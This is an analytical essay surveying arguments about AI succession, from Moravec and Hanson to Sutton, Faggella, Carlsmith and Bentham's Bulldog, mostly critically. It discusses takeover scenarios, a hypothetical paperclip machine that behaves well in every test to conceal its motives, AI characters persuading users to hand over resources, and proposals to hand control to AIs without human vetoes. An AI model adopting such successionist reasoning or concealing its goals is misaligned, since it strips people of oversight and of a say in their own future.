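In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that people depend on two kinds of inheritance. Our distant ancestors inherited almost everything through their genes, but modern people also inherit a fast-growing body of knowledge stored in brains, libraries and computers. This culture still needs people to maintain it, though machines do more of the work each year. Moravec expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, and our DNA would no longer be needed.

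He called this a genetic takeover, in which a new carrier of inherited information replaces an old one. *Memetic Takeover* traces the idea to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that Earth had already seen several takeovers. Moravec applied the idea to people, and his 1989 chapter *Human Culture* is subtitled "A Genetic Takeover Underway".

Moravec did not think this would be a tragedy. He regretted that much of what a person learns is lost when they die, and he hoped people would use their foresight to steer evolution towards minds that could see further. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) said that, depending on the audience's point of view, humanity would have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

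In his 1994 talk, Moravec expected that around 2050, fully automated companies would serve people because of taxes, human customers and laws written into the companies' software. Only people would vote, and engineers would build robots that enjoyed serving people. After about 2100, some companies' divisions in space would outlive their parent firms and start to redesign themselves, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. Moravec expected stronger machines to absorb weaker ones, and thought they might routinely absorb people who waited too long to leave Earth and turn themselves into machines. So even in his account, machines descended from human companies would not necessarily protect people.

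### Hanson's argument from descent

Hanson developed the idea in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He objects to treating future AIs as hostile alien invaders, and to aligning them so completely that, in his view, they would be permanently enslaved.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A person's "genes" are whatever parts of the person code for behaviour, including the behaviour of descendants. | Definition |
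| For at least 10,000 years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture. | Claim about the past |
| People are giving AIs human tendencies, and AIs will tend to give them to the AIs they build. | Observation and prediction |
| AIs are therefore literally our descendants. | Conclusion from the steps above |
| Natural selection favours instincts to favour descendants, even very different ones. | Claim about evolution |
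| Fighting AIs because they are strange is therefore a mistake. | Judgement |

If a mother teaches her daughter to keep promises, the habit counts as a gene in Hanson's sense, although it isn't in the daughter's DNA. A machine that learned to keep promises from human examples would inherit the same gene. Hanson lists awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, music, markets, law, democracy, inquiry and liberty among the tendencies people are giving AIs.

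He accepted that evolved creatures have reason to be wary of rivals living at the same time. But nobody had yet built human-level AIs, so he thought people should regard them as future descendants.

Hanson imagines someone who wants to ban people from leaving Earth. Space is so big that settlers would eventually dominate, and they might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks the ban would be a mistake, because until anyone has left, the future settlers are simply some of our descendants. He argues that AIs are also our descendants, and that they will spread through the range of possible minds as settlers would spread through space.

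Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, that exception would cover almost every parent. A daughter born on Earth could move to Mars, but she couldn't become an AI unless engineers learn to copy human minds into machines. Hanson also accepts that taking sides might make sense once Earth people and space people both exist. By the same reasoning, people could oppose an existing superintelligence that was taking their land, even if they would have been wrong to stop anyone from building it.

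### Cultural and genetic descent

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson mixes up genes and memes. A meme is a piece of culture, such as a tune or a recipe, that people copy from one another. Machines could inherit our memes, but they would carry none of our DNA unless people made a considerable effort to preserve it. The post adds that a human body contains many lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. It argues that on Hanson's definition, even the gut bacteria a person excretes would count as descendants.

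The choice between tracing descent through DNA and tracing it through habits and ideas matters. In an invented example, a couple can afford either to raise two children or to train 20 machines on everything the couple have written and said. Each child inherits half of each parent's DNA and picks up 30% of the couple's habits and ideas. Each machine inherits no DNA but picks up 50% of the habits and ideas.

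| What the couple pass on | Two children | Twenty machines |
|---|---|---|
| Each parent's DNA, in full copies | 1 | 0 |
| The couple's habits and ideas, in full copies | 0.6 | 10 |

The machines are much better for spreading the couple's culture but useless for spreading their DNA. Someone who opposes the machines for the sake of the DNA is not making an evolutionary mistake. According to the blog post, such opposition is a case of genetic inheritance competing with cultural inheritance.

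In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson replies that he uses the word literally, as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection. There, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to, and DNA is only one way to pass on the resemblance. He accepts odd results, such as that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, their movement descends from yours. A computer virus you write also counts as a descendant, as does a novel that influences other novelists.

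This answers the complaint that AIs can't be descendants because they have no DNA. But if a moving pebble can be a descendant, being a descendant is not by itself a reason to care about something. Hanson therefore adds that the descendants most worth favouring are those that inherit more of your features, need your support most, do least harm to your other descendants, and are more likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well on these tests. An AI that took the land our children lived on would clearly fail the test about harm.

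Hanson's claim that culture now matters more than DNA has some scientific support. Waring and Wood (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* and found that culture appears to have more potential than genes to help humans adapt. Other researchers have argued that genes constrain culture. Waring and Wood later proposed that culture is overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution, according to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. They describe a change that is still happening, whereas Hanson says in one essay that culture has dominated for at least 10,000 years and in the other that it has done so for many hundreds of thousands. Their evidence is also about people who learn from one another, so it doesn't show that culture would continue human evolution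 if no people were left.

### What evolution favours and what people should want

Even if Hanson is right that AIs would be our descendants, he still has to explain why people should do what natural selection favours. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Selection favours whatever spreads, and a cruel habit can spread as well as a kind one. Wood similarly warns in Tech Explorist's *Culture could be reshaping human evolution right now* that cultural evolution can produce "both brilliant solutions and brutal consequences".

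Falling birth rates are a practical example. *The demographic transition revisited*, a post on the same blog as *Are AIs really our descendants?*, explains them as a victory of memes over DNA, because people who spend time and money on learning and spreading ideas have less left for raising children. If evolutionary success settled what people should want, a couple who cared about their DNA would have to raise as many children as they could afford, while a couple who cared about their culture might have to raise none and spend all their time and money on spreading their ideas. Few people would accept either obligation.

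Hendrycks uses much the same Darwinian reasoning as Hanson but sees selection in favour of AIs as a danger that people should counteract. Even if the two agreed on all the facts, they could still differ about what to do.

Evolution would favour a human tendency to help AIs only if the AIs carried on that tendency, or something linked to it. Suppose one bird in ten has a habit of feeding any chick it finds. Nine tenths of the food then goes to chicks without the habit, while the birds that have it bear the whole burden, so the habit dies out. A habit of feeding one's own chicks can spread because those chicks tend to inherit it.

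Hanson has a better reply to Hume's point than an appeal to evolution's preferences. He believes much of the recent alarm about AI comes from an evolved fear of strange and powerful outsiders. This fear helped people's descendants survive, so it misfires when it turns people against their descendants. Dread of AI might therefore be no evidence of danger. This is a good reason not to rely on the dread alone, but it doesn't answer people who have other grounds for concern, such as wanting their grandchildren to have somewhere to live.

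People may also be entitled to continue their own line without proving that it is the best one. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people don't need to justify having the goals they have, and are entitled to resist anyone who claims to have found a better use for their part of the universe. One reader replied that humans living 10,000 years from now would be as foreign to him as a civilisation of AIs, so neither would be "us". Another pointed out that AI developers, and the AIs themselves, could claim the same right to pursue their own goals.

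One answer is that a right to continue your own line of descent doesn't include a right to end someone else's. But as the second reader noted, people could gradually lose their influence even if nobody violated their property rights. They would need another reason to object to that, such as a right to a say in how the world develops.

### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, relies less on descent. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that succession to AI is inevitable, for four reasons:

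1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step describes the present, and Sutton needs it to stay true. The other three are predictions. None of the four is a judgement about whether succession would be good, and Sutton told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad. He concludes that power will pass either to AI or to AI-enhanced people, so humans could still be in charge even if his argument is entirely correct.

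The first step is open to doubt because countries could agree on limits to AI without agreeing about much else. The fourth step is weaker still as a general rule. Few states have been led by their best mathematicians, and Sutton himself observes that most people have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons. He could reply that a superintelligence would surpass people by much more than any person surpasses another, in persuasion as well as mathematics. That is plausible, but it supports a prediction about superintelligence rather than a rule about all intelligent things.

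Calling a takeover by superintelligence "inevitable" can also hide how much people could still influence. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 2% each year. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 34 years and 98% after 200. If international controls cut the yearly chance to 1%, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 69 years and is still 87% after 200. A takeover is very likely in the end either way, but the controls would give people about 35 more years before the chance reached 50%. In that time they could try to influence which systems took over and on what terms. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI developers to breeders, who have a similar kind of influence.

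In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) moves explicitly from prediction to judgement, suggesting that AI be seen as an unavoidable new stage in the universe's history, "in which case it should be embraced". But being inevitable doesn't make something welcome. People in an earthquake zone may be certain that a large earthquake will come, and they respond by building stronger houses.

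Sutton gave Patel other reasons to welcome succession. He said people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also sees AI as a major stage in the history of the universe, after dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but he expects people to understand the minds they design and so be able to improve them quickly. Patel was less confident and worried about handing power so fast to "entities we don't fully understand". The sequence of stages also doesn't show that the next one will be better than the last.

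Sutton thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel answered that even a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolshevik Revolution would bring. He also argued that kinship is not enough reason to give successors power. The Nazis were human, but people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving it power. Patel would treat AIs as parents treat children, trying to make them honest and unwilling to do harm but not planning their lives.

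Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values to teach. Patel accepted this but thought that parents can raise children well without settling what true morality is. Sutton then suggested that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this very important. A superintelligence that took over by force would fail this condition even if its arrival had been inevitable.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also considers it unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. This separate moral argument may be a reason to give such systems more freedom, or not to build them at all, but it doesn't follow that people should build machines that will replace humans.

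### Descent without human values

Hanson's argument depends on AIs taking on human tendencies. The paperclip machine gives no weight to love, friendship or liberty, so it has not inherited those values.

His definition of a gene refers to behaviour, though, and the machine might joke with customers and ask after a supplier's children as long as this brought in paperclips. But even its behaviour would match a friend's only when that got it more paperclips, because a friend also helps when there is nothing to gain.

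Moravec gave two reasons why machines might stay decent after outgrowing their built-in laws. Those that began as humans would probably stay humanly decent, since they would have no reason to choose to become psychopaths. In a world of very long-lived beings with vast memories, a trustworthy machine would also find partners more easily than one that cheated. The paperclip machine has no decency to preserve, and it would need a good reputation only with those whose future cooperation it wanted.

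The machine would also have to pass human tendencies on. When it built new machines, it would give them the goal of making paperclips and add a love of music only if that helped. Any human tendencies it had copied for its own use would probably end with it. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson compares lines of descent that end this way to infertile mules and considers them much less valuable than lines that can continue indefinitely.

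Even AIs that began with human values might drift away from them. Hanson argued in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that selection will lead descendants, biological or artificial, to value having more descendants. For example, if a strong world government controlled who could reproduce, they would evolve to seek influence over it in order to reproduce. Friendship and law might likewise survive as useful tools. This view fits poorly with his later argument that AIs are our descendants because they carry on human tendencies for friendship and law.

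The paperclip machine would be our descendant by Hanson's technical definition, because it would use human metallurgy, mathematics and engineering and pass them on to the machines it built. It would be continuing something that took people thousands of years to develop. But it would do this only because these methods help to make paperclips, and it would not inherit the purposes people used them for. It could also know every book and song, but it would need songs and stories only while there were people to persuade. After that, it could delete them to free the storage.

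A superintelligence could be both our descendant and our rival, though Hanson treats AIs only as descendants. A conqueror who learned a city's engineering from its books would be both its enemy and, in the same technical sense, its descendant.

Being made by people isn't enough to make the machine our offspring either. People also make bulldozers, and nobody considers those their children. Hanson's theory requires a descendant to resemble whatever produced it. Sutton, by contrast, told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or be horrified by them. If so, people may call the paperclip machine their child, but nothing about the machine requires them to.

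Parents often love children who reject all their values, so a child need not share its parents' values. A mother may still love a son who has become a murderer, but she can also call the police, and her love gives his victims no reason to accept what he does to them. The parental comparison also fits most people less well than it fits the machine's designers, since a few companies would have built it.

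Real AI systems learn from human writing and may pick up some human tendencies without others. Suppose one were truly curious and honest but cared nothing for friendship. It would have a better claim to be our descendant than the paperclip machine, and it would do better on Hanson's tests the more human features it inherited. But counting features can't show whether curiosity matters as much as kindness, or whether a successor with only one of them would be worth having.

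## Whether a future run by machine successors would be a loss

Hanson also defends machine successors with an argument that doesn't depend on descent. People who fear a takeover expect AIs to end up with values that are worthless from a human point of view. Hanson replies that human values would drift just as far without AI, so anyone who is calm about their distant human descendants has no good reason to dread machines.

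### Value drift without machines

Hanson published *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* in September 2025, after spending a day reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares. They start from the idea that a process can reward one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Evolution rewarded humans' ancestors for eating energy-rich food, but humans invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to find its own equivalent of sucralose, which would satisfy the AI without giving its makers what they hoped for. They think few of the things such an AI might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive.

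They also doubt that the AI would be happy. They compare joy to a rule that every home must contain a prime number of stones, which hardly any alien species would happen to follow. They think an AI is about as unlikely to marvel at the universe unless its makers carefully design it to.

Hanson thinks this reasoning would also apply to our human descendants, because selection and training will shape them too. If we divide all future creatures into a small group, "us", and a large group, "them", we can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger than we are. The same reasoning then implies that they will kill us, so we should prevent them from existing. Few people would accept this conclusion about their great-grandchildren. Hanson also suspects that joy is common among minds and that we can infer something about what a mind will want from how it was trained. He thinks people might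 keep influencing AIs for a long time by rewarding good behaviour, instead of having only one chance at the start.

Some people told Hanson that AI values would change faster than human values. He doesn't see why clock time should matter, compared with how much the creatures involved experience along the way. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's values, leaving 35% of the original values after ten generations. People would take about 250 years to get there, while AIs that replaced themselves every month would take less than a year. The values change equally in both cases, but the speed matters to anyone alive at the start, who would live through the whole of the faster change and have little time to notice a bad turn and correct it.

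Others told Hanson that human desires are harder to change than an AI's. He answers that culture makes people very pliable, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate culture relative to DNA. But some human concerns have lasted. Readers of the *Iliad* still understand a father's grief for his son after about 2,700 years, probably because attachment to children is innate to the human brain. Later generations might lose even that attachment if they could redesign their brains.

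In a recorded debate with Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, Hanson assumed that AIs would start out fairly human-like and keep many human features even after becoming very strange. His comparison depends on this assumption, but the paperclip machine would start at least as far from human values as he expects our descendants to end up.

A reader of Hanson's post replied that chosen change differs from random change. Most ways of putting iron together don't produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a competent engineer can change the design and still have an engine that runs. In the same way, beings who enjoy life can decide to create others who enjoy life. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore fear random change without fearing every change, but they would also have to worry about human values changing wherever nobody chooses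 the direction.

### Carlsmith's case for more steering

Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" the machines, or treating them as a hated out-group. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, these people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, their extra fear of AIs is only favouritism towards their own group.

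Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. If Bob enjoys murder and you don't, you have a good reason to keep him from gaining power. Whether AIs resemble Bob is a question of fact, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson has given too little argument that they don't. Hanson expects AIs to resemble people because they will fill jobs designed for people, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them. But an AI can do a job without sharing human values, and the law might not restrain AIs that held most of the hard power.

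Carlsmith finds Hanson's claim about future humans more interesting. If human values really would drift until our descendants were as alien to us as paperclip maximisers, someone who cares about the future would have a reason to steer human values too. The drift would not be a reason to accept machines with alien values.

People could steer the future while leaving room for today's opinions to change in ways they would endorse after reflection. Steering also need not involve brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Diverting it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, wouldn't alter Sally's mind, because she would never have existed. He concedes that AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing, because it doesn't create a mind from scratch.

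Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, since almost any creature is glad of the process that gave it its values. Even beings that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them. Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks, if they understood our reasons, would be glad they had not controlled us. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, for example, he would be glad the Greeks had not controlled us.

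Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values changed. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after careful reflection. If so, following their example would lead to a future that horrifies us, even after we reflect carefully. Carlsmith doubts that the Greeks would be so horrified, but he shares Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people value and thinks AI researchers should take it seriously.

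None of this makes the paperclip machine a good successor, because Hanson's comparison, even if exact, would show only that the two futures are equally bad.

### Minds with no inner life

One test of a successor's worth is whether it is conscious, meaning it has experiences. If no one in a future civilisation could feel anything, its achievements would benefit nobody. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores how this might happen.

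Bostrom imagined people who have copied their minds into computers and can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. A person might start with arithmetic, then add planning and negotiation. Each step makes her more productive, and people who keep doing everything themselves fall behind. Eventually, the economy might consist of programs working together, with no conscious person among them. Bostrom did not claim that this would happen. A mind organised like a human one might prove the most efficient, but he saw no strong reason to count on it.

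In his other scenario, the workers may still be conscious but give up play, humour, art and idle conversation because these no longer help them compete. As with the machines that made slightly too many copies of themselves, a small advantage in growth would be enough to make these workers the great majority. Minds that still played might also keep multiplying, so the loss would become serious only when the two populations competed for a fixed supply of energy or space.

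Bostrom argued that if evolution favours minds that give up everything except work, the only remedy may be a globally coordinated policy that changes which minds succeed. A world authority could, for example, tax such minds. Successors that began with rich inner lives could therefore lose them if nobody had the power to restrain competition.

It is also hard to tell whether a machine is conscious. A language model can describe feelings convincingly because it has learned from people who had them. Jan Kulveit points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that AI characters claiming to be conscious can form bonds with users and get resources from them, while developers often instruct their models to deny consciousness. Either statement might therefore reflect what succeeded with users or developers, and reveal little about whether the machine is conscious.

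### Faggella's worthy successor

In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes the event. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence US policy. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he would accept human extinction because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them.

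Faggella calls consciousness a flame and humanity the torch that carries it. He thinks people should be willing to pass the flame on if machines could carry it further and have better experiences than any human. He requires these successors to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing new powers and new forms of value.

He would therefore regard some successions as disasters. Consciousness would end if the successor lacked it, and a conscious machine devoted to one narrow goal would never find anything new to value. The paperclip machine might happen to be conscious, but it would invent new technology only while this helped it make more paperclips, and it would have no reason to look for another purpose.

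Faggella's two traits, consciousness and endless inventiveness, don't include kindness, so a tyrant could have both. Faggella hopes that greater minds would discover moral values that people can't imagine, but they could also develop values worse than ours. He would need a third requirement about how the successor treats others, or a reason to think that inventive minds become good.

Others use "successor" to mean something much closer to humanity. An episode of Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, presents Carlsmith's view that the successor is a wiser civilisation powered by AI. People could still belong to such a civilisation, and it would be easier to welcome than a machine that replaced them.

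### Preferring one's own kind

In a 2025 essay on LessWrong, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humans with machines because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. Her argument doesn't depend on humans being more valuable, and she accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same about humanity.

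Supporters of succession call this speciesism, an unfair bias towards one's own species. Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it in 2015, when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Faggella similarly told his audience that tying morality for ever "to 23 chromosomes" would be a mistake.

The accusation is fair against someone who denies that a machine's suffering could matter, but it is weaker against Panickssery. A person can want humanity to continue and still oppose cruelty to AIs, just as a father can feed his own daughter first and still think other children's hunger matters. Carlsmith observes that even Yudkowsky is generally happy to care about the welfare of machines that can feel.

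Racists have also defended exclusion as loyalty to their own kind, so loyalty needs limits. It can justify giving your group extra help but not robbing or enslaving outsiders. Declining to build a successor stays within this limit, because it harms no existing machine. Shutting down AIs that already existed and could suffer would be much harder to defend.

Panickssery accepts gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and approves of it. She compares this to human evolution from apes. She argues that it would have been quite different if apes had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over.

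Samuel's humanist reply starts from a similar point, that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us." When someone says that a more valuable species could replace us, she asks for whom it would be more valuable. On this view, people may refuse to be replaced even by a superior machine. But a machine that cared about itself could say the same, so her principle gives each side a reason to prefer its own future without showing that the machine's would be worthless.

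Vox's report also criticises humanists who want to preserve people exactly as they are. Farming changed the shape of human jaws long before anyone thought of editing genes, so "human" has never been a fixed category. Pope Leo has called on people in the age of AI to "remain profoundly human". Samuel reads this kind of humanism as allowing technology to cure disease but not to enhance the species, and thinks it gives too little guidance. She wants humanists to say which changes they would welcome, because otherwise technologists will decide.

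Some changes to humans might also amount to replacing them. Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists who reject succession by AI still want posthumans to replace our species. They hope to become these posthumans themselves, perhaps by having their minds copied into computers. Panickssery could accept such a replacement only if it happened gradually and each generation approved. People who couldn't afford the transformation, or didn't want it, might be left out. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that not everyone would make it through.

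Musk's position has become less clear. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over control. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humanity.

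### What is owed to people alive now

About eight billion people could lose their lives or their influence in a takeover, and nobody has asked for their consent. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future. Anyone who wanted machines to inherit it instead would have to force or trick people, and neither would make the succession right.

He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later. If so, even a unanimous vote would not be enough, and his objection can't rest on consent alone. He must also think that the loss of future human generations matters in itself, or that extinction would betray the earlier generations who struggled to get us here. He gives that second reason too.

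Losing influence is different from being killed. People usually think a government may make changes that many citizens oppose if those citizens had a vote and can reverse the decision later. A superintelligence that took permanent control would offer no such chance. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even optimistic visions of life after AGI leave people little room to determine their own future. A developer at a large AI company told her that he did not prefer permanent human disempowerment but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived.

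Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work, distinguishes loyalty to people who exist from loyalty to the human species. The two can conflict, as these hypothetical outcomes show.

| Outcome | People alive now | The species |
|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | Die early | Ends |
| Machines kill everyone, then raise new people from stored embryos | Die early | Continues |
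| People live long, comfortable lives but have no children | Live well | Ends |
| A future without advanced AI | Die of age and disease as they do today | Continues |

Someone who cares only about the species should prefer the second outcome to the third. Most people would find that preference monstrous, which suggests they care more about individual people than about the species. But many would also regard the third outcome as a serious loss, and not only because they wanted grandchildren.

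Putting living people first can even favour building AI quickly. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would develop medicines that doubled this. If there were a 10% chance that it killed everyone immediately, the average person could expect 72 years with the AI and 40 without it. Building it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk was below 50%. Someone who cared about the species would probably refuse a far smaller risk, because extinction would also rule out every later generation. The calculation also ignores the option of waiting until the risk is lower, and a developer isn't entitled to gamble with other people's lives just because the average outcome is favourable.

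Someone who cares only about people alive today could accept the paperclip machine if it left those people alone until they died of old age. They would be relying on the machine to find it worthwhile to respect people's property for that long.

### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AIs to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but only if they first meet the conditions below.

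| Condition | What people should look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence of no hidden motives, from consistent conduct or from examining the system's internal workings |
| Philosophical ability | Interest in moral truth, and skill that professional philosophers rate above the best humans |
| Openness to change | Willingness to revise its values when it meets good arguments |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
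| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it would make |
| Testing | Success with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company |

The argument for handing control to such AIs is that they could be more virtuous than people, understand harder problems and decide more quickly. If people kept a veto, they might overrule the AI mainly when it was right, as a beginner would if he could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People also have a long record of moral errors, and Bentham's Bulldog worries that a human-run civilisation would neglect vast numbers of digital minds, just as most people ignore the suffering of wild animals today.

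Under the proposal, people could keep the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. A legal process might allow humans to take back control if the handover came early. Governments could also require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, so that no company could use its own AI to seize power.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that, if there are moral truths, handing control to AI could bring about the best possible world. Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a world that compromised among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of that value, and that a world without a handover would have less than 10% of the compromise's value. If the best world is worth 100, a human-run world is then worth less than 1. If a bad AI would produce nothing of value, even a 1% chance of a good one would make handing over control better than never doing so.

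Yet Bentham's Bulldog wants people to wait for strong evidence of alignment. Using the same figures, if ten years of testing raised the chance of a good AI from 50% to 90%, the expected value would rise from 50 to 90. The delay would take up very little of a future that could last for millions of years.

All of this depends on guesses that human-run worlds would have very low value, and on counting the welfare of digital minds that nobody has created yet. Some philosophers hold that there is no moral reason to create extra happy beings, although we must treat them well once they exist. On that view, not building those minds would deprive nobody.

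The conditions would also be hard to check. Like the paperclip accountant, a patient paperclip machine could behave well in every test, so researchers would have to examine the system itself to find its motives. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once people are confident of an AI's philosophical ability, they could ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true. But experts might mistake persuasive arguments for good ones, as Kulveit warns, noting that some characters played by ChatGPT's GPT-4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

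Kulveit would rather first make humanity wiser, individually and collectively, and then let those wiser people decide whether to hand the future over to machines. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that they would act on what they learned, because people often ignore moral conclusions that seem strange or require sacrifice. For example, many people decide that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it.

Bentham's Bulldog also uses value drift to argue for handing control to AIs. The argument is that human values will either stay fixed, which would preserve our mistakes, or change under competitive pressure until they are alien to us, while reflective AIs would at least change their values for good reasons. This is close to Carlsmith's point that people who fear drift should steer more, except that AIs would do the steering.

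The middle position does not support a successor that lacks human values. Bentham's Bulldog writes that it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control of the world, and also worries about profit-maximising AIs with no moral aims. Kulveit accuses some supporters of succession of defending the modest claim that some form of it might one day be desirable, then proceeding as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good.

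### Why the successor view spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mainly about why people adopt the successor view. Kulveit attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many AI developers know the arguments that AI could end in disaster, but they are helping to build it and want to think of themselves as good. People outside the industry may dread extinction or grieve over becoming obsolete. Many also believe that technology usually improves life, or want to be on the winning side of history.

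The successor view relieves all of these tensions, because in it the developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks the view could have arisen without anyone designing it for this purpose. People combine familiar ideas, such as that AIs are our children or that progress is inevitable, in many ways, and the combinations that relieve the most discomfort tend to spread.

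This account is plausible, although Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to test it. The account also doesn't bear on whether the view is true, a question he says he is setting aside. Someone with a lump may be relieved to believe it is harmless, but the relief is no evidence either way, so a doctor still has to examine the lump.

The account does affect how much we should learn from the number of believers. Suppose a developer would have a 60% chance of accepting the successor view if it were true and a 55% chance if it were false, because it is comforting either way. If we initially thought the view was 50% likely to be true, learning that she accepts it should raise that only to about 52%. Her arguments could still move us much further if they were good.

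One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write a similar essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about pessimism. Hanson already attributes fear of AI to an evolved suspicion of outsiders. Even if both psychological explanations are correct, we still would not know whether machine successors would be a loss.

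### A paperclip machine that enjoys its work

Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total well-being they contain, could defend even the paperclip machine if it were happy. Suppose eight billion people each have 50 units of happiness, for a total of 400 billion. If the machine replaced them with a trillion copies of itself that each had one unit, the total would rise to a trillion. A utilitarian who counts only happiness would have to call this an improvement, even though the machine doesn't care about happiness.

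But the machine would have no reason to stay happy. If its enjoyment used 1% of its computing power, it could remove the enjoyment and make more paperclips. Its happiness would last only if it used no computing power, or if a mind couldn't work efficiently without it. Whether the future had any value would then depend on the answer to Bostrom's question about whether efficient minds need an inner life. Suffering might be equally useful, and then a future with the trillion copies would be far worse than an empty one.

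A utilitarian who wanted machines to inherit the world would do much better to build a machine whose final goal included the happiness of everyone affected. That machine would value human welfare for its own sake, so it would not lack human values.
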